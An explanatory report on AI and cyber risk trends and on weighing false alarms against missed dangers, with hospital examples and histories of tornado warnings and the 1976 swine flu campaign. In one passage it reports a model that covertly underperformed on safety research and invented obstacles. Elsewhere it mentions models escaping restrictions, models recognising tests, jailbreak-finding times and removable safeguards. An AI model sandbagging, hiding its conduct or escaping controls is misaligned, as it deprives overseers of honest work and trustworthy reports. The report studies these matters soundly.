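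The backlog of unrepaired flaws could make the danger worse than if nobody had looked for them. A flaw is hard to exploit while no one knows about it. But once a researcher has found it with a model that others can use, an attacker can probably find it too, and each month without a repair gives them more time. As in the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, better tools don't reduce the danger if defenders repair too few of the flaws they find.

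Some software maintainers have changed how they handle reports of security flaws. Since 26 October, the volunteers behind curl, a data-transfer program included in many other products, have accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public and kept the private channel for serious flaws. More than 90% of the reports they had received in recent years were less than serious, and working in public lets more people help. However, it also lets attackers read about the less serious flaws.

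Organisations that use software also face a backlog, since they can't install 100,000 fixes. In June, CISA told US federal agencies to rank flaws with four questions: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the worst case, an agency must install the fix within three days and also check whether someone has already broken in. Our hospital could apply the same questions and measure its progress by the number of exploited flaws that stay open on its systems for more than three days. The board would learn more about the hospital's risk from that number than from any national total.

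### Safeguards on AI models

Safeguards on closed models have become harder to defeat, at least for some dangerous requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions, in this case about biological weapons. They needed about 10 minutes to find one for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one.

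That is roughly a fortyfold improvement. But the institute's experts had still found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested, and seven hours of work would deter a curious amateur more than a determined group. The comparison is also a year old and covers only two models and one subject, biological misuse, which developers tend to protect against most heavily. A hospital shouldn't assume that safeguards against fraud or hacking are equally strong.

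Stronger safeguards on closed models do little against the attacks the NCSC described in November, because many of those attackers use open-weight models, whose safeguards they can remove. The average safeguard an attacker faces can therefore get weaker even as the leading companies improve theirs.

### How models behave

Evidence on alignment is mixed too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of alignment training carry over to very different situations. They trained older Claude models to give people good advice on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test built from fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though the training had not put the models themselves in dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents that explain how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

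When the researchers instead trained models directly on cases like those in the test, their scores improved on that test but not in separate audits. A developer could therefore report steadily better scores while its models behaved no better elsewhere.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging account. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that good generalisation is possible with the right training, while Lindsey describes what often happens in practice.

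OpenAI found that one problem clearly worsened between models. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some research when it believed the purpose was safety, and did not tell anyone. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when told the work was capabilities research, and about 10% when told it was safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had shown essentially no gap.

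The model's ethical doubts seem to be part of the explanation. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that for many of them an open refusal would arguably have been right. That makes the motive look less sinister, but the concealment is still a problem, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

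This failure matters more than its size suggests, because developers increasingly rely on AI to do safety research. If a model quietly does three-eighths less of that work than it could, safeguards will improve more slowly than the developer expects. The result shows that a more capable model can behave worse than its predecessor in a way that ordinary monitoring misses. It comes from one model and one set of tasks, though, so it doesn't establish that models in general are becoming less honest.

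### What 272 experts expected

Where there are no counts of past harm, researchers can ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included university researchers, government policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies.

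The study used the Delphi method. In each of three rounds, experts gave ratings and reasons, read other participants' anonymous answers and could then revise their own. The method lets people learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior. The experts considered 24 risks, and each estimated severity only for risks within their expertise, spreading probability across five levels from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

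They did this for two versions of the period from 2025 to 2030. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risk. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for some of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
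| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five were still above 10%, and none fell below 5%. In health care, the experts were most concerned about loss of privacy, discrimination, and people relying on AI too much.

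Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these numbers as if the risks were independent. For 18 risks with a 10% chance each, that would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. But the survey did not ask about the combined chance, and the risks are probably related. For example, one large cyber attack could count under several headings.

The threshold is also broad. A loss of $100 billion is far more likely than a million deaths, and experts may have pictured different disasters. In forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

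Averages can also hide disagreement. If nine experts put a risk at 5% and one puts it at 80%, the average is 12.5%, which none of them believes. People who have chosen to study a danger may think it larger than others do.

Comparing the two columns is probably more useful to planners than either column alone, because the same experts, with the same definitions and biases, made both sets of estimates. They thought that moderate efforts would cut several of the largest risks by almost half. But the researchers deliberately kept the description of those efforts short, so each expert had to imagine what they would be.

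The study doesn't establish whether risk is rising. Its 21.5% figure is a total for five years, which could come from a steady yearly risk of about 4.7%, a low risk that rises or a high one that falls. The experts also answered before Mythos, the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and the autumn attacks. A second survey with the same questions would show whether their expectations had changed, but not whether they were right.

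### Rising, improving and unmeasured

In cyber security, capability and access are both growing, and the number of exploited flaws has risen by at least half. Breach reports in Japan have also risen, so steeply that double counting probably doesn't explain the increase. Exposure is probably growing too, because so many organisations now depend on the same outside services. However, large software makers are repairing flaws faster than ever, and mathematical proofs have begun to protect small amounts of important code. For an ordinary hospital, these improvements have probably not kept pace with attackers since September. But two or three months of data can't show whether this is the start of a long rise or of a temporary peak.

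Safeguards against biological misuse have improved on closed models, but models have also become more capable, and more people can run one without safeguards. Nobody publishes a count of people who try to use AI to make a weapon, so it is impossible to say whether the better safeguards outweigh the other two changes.

There is no good national count of everyday failures either. When a nurse catches a wrong drug dose, the hospital may record an ordinary medication error without noting that an AI tool suggested the dose. When nobody catches it, there may be no record. More reports of AI errors could mean that the tools are getting worse, that more wards are using them or that staff have become better at noticing errors. To tell these apart, a hospital needs to record how often people use each tool as well as how often it fails. The Delphi results suggest that rankings by severity give such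 harms too little weight. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when experts chose what concerned them most.

Rare catastrophes are the hardest harms to measure. No AI catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths has happened in the four years since ChatGPT brought AI models to a mass public. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only a constant yearly chance above about 53%. A change in the risk would not be visible either. If the yearly chance doubled from 1% to 2%, the probability of another three years without such a catastrophe would fall only from 97% to 94%.

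Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they offer more evidence. OpenAI's models escaped their restrictions several times in 2026, and each escape provided some evidence about which barriers fail. But outsiders learn about most near misses only when a company chooses to disclose them, and a company that improves its monitoring will find more of them even if its models become safer. METR therefore based its judgement that catastrophic risk was low in July on an assessment of what the models could do, since there is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

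## How to weigh a false alarm against a missed danger

Organisations have to decide whether to prepare for rare AI catastrophes without knowing whether the risk is rising or falling. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for comparing the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a missed danger.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a council can grit a road at a cost *C*, and ice on the ungritted road would cause accidents and delays with a loss *L*. Gritting costs *C* whatever the weather, while not gritting costs *p* × *L* on average, where *p* is the probability of ice. The council should therefore grit when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on weather forecasting, traces this rule back to work by Ångström in 1922. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking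 whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

Few precautions against AI prevent the whole loss. If a preparation removes only a fraction *e* of it, the expected costs are:

- without preparing: *p* × *L*
- with preparing: *C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*

Preparing is cheaper when *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *C*, so the threshold becomes

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

Suppose our hospital belongs to a group that would lose £100 million in a major attack, and that £2 million of preparations would halve the loss. The preparations are worth paying for if the chance of an attack is above 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%.

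| Chance of an attack | Expected cost without preparing | Expected cost with preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £2 million | £3 million |
| 4% | £4 million | £4 million |
| 10% | £10 million | £7 million |

The threshold is low because failing to prepare for an attack costs far more than preparing for one that never comes. If the group prepares and no attack comes, it wastes £2 million. If it doesn't prepare and an attack comes, it loses £50 million that it could have saved by spending £2 million, so the mistake costs £48 million, or 24 times as much.

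Many events that people call unlikely have probabilities above such a threshold. On the NCSC's scale, an "unlikely" attack (25–35%) would clearly justify preparing, and even "a remote chance" (up to 5%) could be enough.

Whether the risk will rise or fall matters only if the change would move the probability across the threshold. If the chance of an attack is 10%, the group should prepare whether it expects that chance to double or to halve. If the chance is 6%, a fall to 3% would change the decision, so the group would have good reason to debate the trend.

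### Why sensible warnings are often false

Suppose 2% of new AI models are dangerous, in the sense that each would lead to a £100 million attack on the hospital group. A test catches 90% of the dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models:

- 20 are dangerous, and the test flags 18 of them.
- 980 are harmless, and the test flags 98 of them.

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are true, or about 16%. The test is fairly accurate, but harmless models are so much more common that they produce most of the alarms.

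The group should still act on every alarm, because the 16% chance that a flagged model is dangerous is well above its 4% threshold. If the test finds nothing, that chance falls to about 0.2%, and the group doesn't need to prepare. Preparing only after an alarm costs the group an average of £1.33 million per model, compared with £2 million if it never prepares and £3 million if it always does.

A test with fewer false alarms can easily be worse. Suppose the testers demand stronger evidence, and the test now wrongly flags only 1% of harmless models but catches just 60% of dangerous ones. More than half of its alarms are now true, so someone who compared the two tests on that basis would choose this one. But the average cost rises to £1.44 million, because the group is unprepared for eight dangerous models instead of two.

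### Ninety-nine false alarms

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argues that people are too afraid of crying wolf. She points out that the boy in the fable lied, but people now use the phrase for honest warnings about dangers that never came. If a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. She worries that people who see real risks from AI keep quiet because they think they will be believed only once.

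Her arithmetic is the cost-loss rule with a threshold of 1%, and it assumes that responding to the alarm prevents the whole loss. If the response prevents only half of it, 49 false alarms are worth tolerating for each correct one. The figure is also an average. When each warning has a 1% chance of being right, there is a 37% chance that 100 in a row will be false.

The argument doesn't account for who pays. An agency can issue a warning cheaply, but every hospital that responds has to find staff and money. If responding costs a small clinic a tenth of the possible loss, it should tolerate at most nine false alarms for each true one. Even when responding is worthwhile on average, an organisation may run out of money before the true alarm comes. At £2 million each, 99 false alarms would cost our hospital group £198 million.

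It is also hard to tell whether someone who warns of danger is reliable. If somebody gives 50 independent warnings of a 1% danger and those estimates are accurate, there is a 61% chance that nothing happens, so a record of 50 false alarms barely counts against them. If they had put the danger at 10% each time, the chance of that record would be only 0.5%. Grace proposes collecting large numbers of people's predictions and scoring them, which works only if people state probabilities. Even then, a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster may look false afterwards.

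### When people stop listening

Roulston and Smith also defend the boy in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (2004), using rough modern prices. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, responding costs $60. If a wolf eats three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The boy should therefore call when he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf, so as many as nine in ten of his calls could be false. The villagers stopped responding when about two in three of his calls had been false.

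Roulston and Smith then assume that people become less likely to act on warnings as more of them turn out false. In that case, the best threshold for issuing a warning can be well above *C*/*L*. In one example, it rises from 1% to about 30%, and using the higher threshold more than halves the expected cost.

For example, if the hospital group's staff act on every alarm, the more sensitive of its two tests is better. If they get tired of false alarms and act on only half of that test's alarms, its average cost rises from £1.33 million to £1.67 million per model. The stricter test, at £1.44 million, is then better, provided staff act on all of its alarms. The two tests cost the same when staff act on about five in six alarms from the sensitive one.

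This reasoning doesn't justify keeping quiet about rare catastrophes. The saving in Roulston and Smith's example is large only if people are just mildly impatient with false alarms and confident forecasts are fairly common. When confident forecasts are rare and people are very impatient, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because they respond only to near-certain warnings, which hardly ever come. Roulston and Smith also assumed, rather than measured, how quickly people stop listening.

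One recommendation is to give people the probability and let them decide. If a forecaster issues only a warning, they have to guess what each organisation would lose from a false alarm or a missed danger, and how many false alarms it would tolerate. Given a forecast of 7%, a hospital that acts at 4% would take precautions, while a clinic that acts at 10% would not. The Five Eyes warning in June gave no probabilities, so organisations couldn't compare it with their own thresholds.

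### Irreversible losses and the value of waiting

The cost-loss rule suits a council that grits roads every winter, because its good and bad decisions average out. The rule is less suitable for a hospital that a single attack could close permanently. The hospital's board can allow for this by giving the loss more weight. If it counts permanent closure as a £300 million loss, the threshold falls from 4% to 1.3%.

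Spending can be irreversible too, which is a reason to wait for more information. Suppose the hospital group thinks there is a 10% chance that a new criminal gang is able and willing to attack it. Preparing now has an expected cost of £7 million. If the police will find out for certain within six months, the group could wait and spend the £2 million only if the danger is real. Provided the gang can't attack before the group is ready, the expected cost of waiting is

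10% × (£2 million + £50 million) = £5.2 million

Waiting therefore saves £1.8 million. But if the gang is real and has a 60% chance of attacking first, waiting costs about £8.1 million, more than preparing now. The two choices cost the same when that chance is 37.5%. If the police might also get the answer wrong, waiting is worth less.

Climate economists also have to choose between acting early and waiting to learn more. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that early action has an advantage when learning is slow and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. Knowledge about AI risk is improving, but models that recognise when they are being tested slow that learning, and criminals can get hold of a new AI ability within months. The case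 for waiting to prepare for AI-enabled attacks is therefore usually weak, though there is a stronger case for waiting to buy an expensive product that may be obsolete next year.

Organisations can also pay for a small trial before they commit. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares waiting, running a limited pilot and fully deploying AI in a business. A firm that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about its own operations, while a firm that runs a pilot learns about them without committing to the full cost. The same reasoning applies to defences. Our hospital could try round-the-clock monitoring on one ward's systems. It would then know how many alerts its staff can handle before it signs a contract for the whole site.

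Waiting is only an option, however, if the organisation will still be able to act later. A hospital that plans to hire a monitoring company when trouble starts may find that the company is too busy because other hospitals have called it at the same time.

AI developers that want to pause for safety research must also choose when to do it. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an early pause protects more of the development that follows. A later pause may teach researchers more, because they can work with stronger models and their findings have less time to go out of date. But the developer runs more risk before a late pause, and the pause itself may be hazardous. If research is equally productive at any time and its results stay useful, pausing early is best. Waiting is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and findings from an earlier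 pause would lose much of their value.

### Preparations that take years

The hospital group can't wait for a test to flag a dangerous model, because replacing old equipment takes too long. It has to decide before the test whether to replace the equipment, when the chance that any one model is dangerous is only 2%.

That is below the 4% threshold, but new equipment protects against every dangerous model that appears during its life. If five models come out in that time and each independently has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 9.6%. The group should therefore compare the cost of slow preparations with the risk over several years, rather than judge each announcement separately.

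Preparations don't help against attacks that come before they are finished. If two of the five models appear while the work is under way, the chance of an attack over the remaining three is 5.9%, which still justifies the spending. If four appear in that time, the chance is 2%, and the group would do better to spend its money on something faster, such as rehearsing with paper records. A hospital that keeps postponing slow work can therefore reach a point where work that was once worth doing no longer is.

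### The case against worst-case reasoning

People sometimes imagine the worst outcome and prepare as if it were certain. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security expert Schneier (2010) argues that this leads to bad decisions. He was writing mainly about terrorism, but his objections apply to AI as well. He objects that people who think this way count the possible harm and ignore the benefits. They expect anyone who proposes something new to prove that disaster is impossible. They also treat ignorance as a reason to act, because the less they know, the more they can imagine.

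Schneier's best objection to worst-case thinking is that it can support opposite conclusions. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but a country without one might run short of electricity. A hospital could ban an AI tool that reads scans because the tool might miss a cancer, or rush to install it because tired doctors might miss one.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) makes a similar case against strong versions of the precautionary principle, which call for regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that such a principle, applied consistently, forbids everything, including doing nothing. A regulator that holds back new drugs until it is sure they are safe also keeps them from patients they would have saved. During the sniper attacks around Washington in 2002, people took precautions that probably increased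 their risk, such as driving farther than they needed to.

Sunstein's discussion of arsenic in drinking water shows how precautions can cause deaths. In the worst case, the existing American limit might have allowed more than 100 deaths a year. A stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Expensive rules may cause deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Estimates ranged from one death for every $7 million of regulatory spending to one for every $50 million, and Sunstein considered $15 million among the most careful estimates. At that rate, the stricter limit would cause about 13 deaths a year. It could therefore have saved many lives or caused more deaths than it prevented. Sunstein stresses that researchers dispute the link between spending and deaths, but a regulator who looks only at the worst case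 for arsenic would not consider whether the stricter limit might cause deaths too.

Planners can account for these side effects in the cost-loss rule by counting them in *C*. Suppose the hospital group's £2 million of preparations include disconnecting an AI tool, which delays diagnoses and does as much harm as losing another £3 million. The total cost is then £5 million, and the threshold rises from 4% to 10%.

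Schneier thinks people who propose a change should have to justify it. This principle doesn't settle which side has to justify its proposal, because releasing a powerful AI model is a change, and so is a law that forbids its release.

### The reply from irreversible catastrophe

Sunstein accepts weaker forms of precaution, and his later article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defends two. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, he thinks they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When an outcome could be catastrophic, he thinks special precautions against the worst case make sense, partly because people often underestimate how much even a small chance of an enormous loss matters, and partly because regulators sometimes can't assign probabilities at all.

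This is a good reply to the criticism that worst-case planners ignore probability, since a very large *L* can justify action even when *p* is very low. Suppose £2 million of preparations would halve the £10 billion of damage from a failure of a region's power and hospitals. The preparations would be worth their cost if the probability of that failure were above 0.04%.

Estimates of the probability of a deliberate attack can be wrong by a factor of ten, as the House of Lords committee found. If the best estimate is 0.1%, the true figure might be 0.01%, which would make the preparations a waste of money, or 1%, which would make them well worth the money. The worst case is a reason to look for precautions, but it doesn't justify an expensive one without some evidence that the probability is above the threshold.

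The reply works best for measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and unlikely to create new dangers, including many no-regret measures. LawAI, which studies law and AI, calls its version "radical optionality". It wants governments to adopt policies that preserve their ability to make good decisions about AI later and that improve safety without hindering innovation much. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) similarly asks national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. Despite the paper's title, this advice does not treat the worst case as certain.

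The risk of irreversible catastrophe is less useful for choosing between two options when both might lead to it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence in which an accident would ruin everyone. If a developer thinks its rival will go ahead anyway and is just as likely to cause the accident, the expected harm is the same whether the developer waits or not. Only the advantage of winning then affects its decision, so it races however bad the disaster would be. This reasoning may not hold if the developer's restraint would make the rival slow down, or if the developer could make its own system safer than the rival's. The hospital is in an easier position, because replacing its old equipment doesn't make anyone else more dangerous.

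### Pricing disasters that have not happened

To use the cost-loss rule, planners need some estimate of *L*, which is hard to get for a disaster that has never happened. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest borrowing a method from terrorism insurance.

Since 2016 the US government has run a yearly "data call" as part of the terrorism insurance guarantee that RAND studied in 2007. The Treasury writes a detailed scenario and asks insurers what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers have been required to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of those required to respond do so.

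The scenarios are specific. One described a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, and gave the wind speed and direction. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and claims for injured workers. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider at about the same time. Insurers are told how soon the cloud service recovers, so they all estimate losses from the same event. The modelled losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion.

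Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run the same exercise for AI catastrophes. The terrorism programme costs only $4–7 million a year. They argue that insurers have the staff and experience to estimate losses, which ordinary war games don't do systematically, and that writing a detailed scenario helps people think of ways to prevent it. Insurers wouldn't need to understand AI perfectly, because a cyber attack or an epidemic does similar kinds of damage whether or not AI helped cause it.

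They also expect the exercise to discourage exaggerated fears, but this is less certain. The terrorism data call collects loss estimates from insurers, but no estimate of how likely the scenario is. If the Treasury published a $240 billion estimate for an AI disaster without a probability, people could easily use it for the kind of worst-case reasoning that Schneier criticises.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the idea that deals with this better. It proposes that one group write the scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Keeping the groups apart makes the writers' enthusiasm for a good story less likely to influence the estimates. The groups would repeat the exercise to gradually identify disasters nobody had imagined. But the underwriters would still have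 no past AI catastrophes to learn from, so their probabilities would be much weaker evidence than their loss estimates.

Insurers are already uneasy about AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they lack data on the frequency and size of AI losses. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. However, estimating a loss doesn't require insuring it, and the data call covers losses that the government would have to share.

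Insurers' estimates count only insured losses, so they would miss much of the harm to patients whose operations a hospital cancels. Carpenter and colleagues also concede that an AI catastrophe could be global or could set off others, which a scenario about one city or one cloud provider doesn't capture. These estimates would therefore often understate *L* and make the threshold for preparing too high.

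Our hospital group could run a small version itself by describing a two-week loss of its computers in a particular month and asking each department to estimate the cost, including harm to patients. Suppose the estimates total between £40 million and £200 million. With the same £2 million of preparations, the threshold would be 10% at the lower figure and 2% at the higher one. If the board thinks the chance of such an attack is about 15%, it can approve the spending without working out which figure is right. If it thinks the chance is 5%, a better estimate of the loss is worth paying for.

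## What false alarms, complacency and over-preparation have cost

The hospital group can only guess what an attack would cost it. But other organisations have already raised false alarms, missed dangers or prepared for the wrong ones, and in some cases there are figures for the consequences.

### Tornado warnings

The clearest evidence on false alarms comes from American tornado warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and soon learn whether each one was right. A warning is false if no tornado touches down in the area it covers while it is in force. About three-quarters of warnings are false. The share varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people suffer more harm where false alarms are more common.

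Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for differences such as strength and how much notice people had. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. This suggests that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, but the evidence is indirect because Simmons and Sutter had no record of who took shelter.

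Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, phoned 804 people within about a month of 17 tornadoes or warnings and asked what they had done. Each extra percentage point in a county's share of false alarms lowered the odds that people took any protective action by about 2%. If 60% of people act on a warning in one county, that implies about 55% would act in a similar county where the share is ten points higher.

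People didn't seem to know how many of their warnings were false. Nearly two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at one or two on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. Only 11% of the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* and found that neither the share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people acted. People who *thought* false alarms were common were more likely to act. But about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, and the average share of false alarms was nearly 90%. With so few counties where warnings were usually accurate, the researchers could have missed a real effect.

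False alarms may do their damage by reducing trust in forecasters. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Forecasters can partly counter this by being open about uncertainty. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports experiments in which people trusted a warning more, and understood it better, when it included the chance of a tornado.

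People who don't act on a warning may still be listening. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on one day in 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely, even though the local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day, but many had nowhere safe to go. Eleven of the dead were in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. The sample is small and leaves out the people who died, but it suggests that a small clinic that seems to be ignoring security warnings may have nobody who can install the fix.

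### What it cost to have fewer false alarms

In May 2011, a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the National Weather Service found residents had become desensitised to the sirens. Forecasters then seem to have required stronger evidence before issuing warnings.

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, report that forecasters warned of 70% of tornadoes in advance in 2011, but only about 50% from 2013 to 2016. For the tornadoes they did warn of in advance, the average notice fell from about 19 minutes before 2012 to 16 afterwards. Forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning without getting better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones.

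According to The Christian Science Monitor, the share of warnings that were false alarms fell only from 73% to 70% between 2011 and 2015, while the share of tornadoes detected fell from 75% to 58% (by a slightly different measure from the one Brooks and Correia use). For every 100 tornadoes, that works out to roughly 68 fewer false alarms and 17 more tornadoes without a warning, or about four false alarms avoided for each extra tornado missed.

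That looks like a bad trade if a missed tornado does far more than four times the harm of a false alarm. But most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes, and fewer false alarms may have made people readier to respond to the remaining warnings. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that the two effects are about the same size, so the weather service would have to predict tornadoes better to save lives, rather than accept more misses for fewer false alarms or the reverse.

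These findings apply best to frequent warnings, such as the alerts hospital staff get from security software or from an AI tool that checks drug doses. Staff often find out within hours whether an alert was right, so the hospital can measure how many alerts are false and how many its staff act on. The findings are much weaker evidence about rare warnings of catastrophe, such as an AI-designed pandemic, because it might take years to learn whether even one of them was right.

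### The swine flu campaign of 1976

Pandemics are a closer comparison for rare AI disasters. In February 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests showed that it had spread from person to person, infecting more than 200 recruits. The US government decided to vaccinate the whole population.

*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insiders' account. David Sencer ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC) during the campaign and lost his job soon after it stopped, so he had reason to defend it. In March 1976, officials had used the cost-loss rule without numbers when they told the health secretary that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

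They also had little time. Drug companies grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the year's supply. If farmers slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did at that point, production couldn't start again for several months.

The pandemic never came. The campaign vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December. Its known costs include:

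- **Money.** The budget was $137 million.
- **Illness.** *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 450 cases. Later studies disagreed about whether flu vaccines cause the disorder at all.
- **Legal claims.** GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program*, by the US government's auditors, counted almost 4,000 claims and 1,000 lawsuits by 1981. An earlier report, GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program*, shows that by December 1978 people had claimed $3.16 billion and the government had paid $36,600, though most claims were still open.
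- **Trust.** Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination. That is plausible, but the article offers no measurements of it.

The vaccine can't be credited with preventing a pandemic, because about four in five Americans were never vaccinated and the virus still didn't spread among them. The alarm was false, but making the vaccine was probably sensible even if the chance of a pandemic was only a few per cent, because one could have killed tens of thousands of people.

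It is less clear whether officials were right to start vaccinating people. One of the CDC's advisers had wanted to store the vaccine until the virus reappeared. Sencer and Millar reply that influenza would have spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations. Their figures support this, since vaccinating the whole country at 4.5 million people a week would have taken about 48 weeks. But by the time the campaign started in the autumn, officials had looked for the virus for months without finding it spreading beyond Fort Dix. They could have vaccinated the people at highest risk first and set a date to reconsider. Neustadt and Fineberg discuss programme reviews before any other lesson in *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study of the affair.

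Politics made it harder to change course. President Ford had announced the campaign himself, with two famous vaccine scientists beside him, and Sencer and Millar now think this was a mistake. A hospital chief executive who publicly promises to ban an AI tool could find it just as hard to bring it back when the evidence improves.

The campaign also showed that precautions can have rare side effects that go unnoticed until millions of people are exposed. A trial with 5,000 people would probably have missed a side effect that affects one person in 100,000. Similarly, a faulty update to security software, which companies had installed to protect themselves, caused the global computer outage of July 2024. If every hospital switches on a new AI monitoring system in the same week, a rare fault could affect all of them at once, so it is safer to start with a few.

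The comparison with AI is weaker on probabilities. Health officials in 1976 could use the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 to estimate roughly how often one occurs, but nobody can yet make such an estimate for AI catastrophes.

### Britain's influenza plan

Britain made a different mistake with Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease.

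The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's main strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. It dealt largely with coping with many sick and dying people, and much less with stopping a disease from spreading. In the public risk register of 2017, officials estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people in Britain, but that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100. By the end of 2023, more than 235,000 people in the UK had died with Covid-19.

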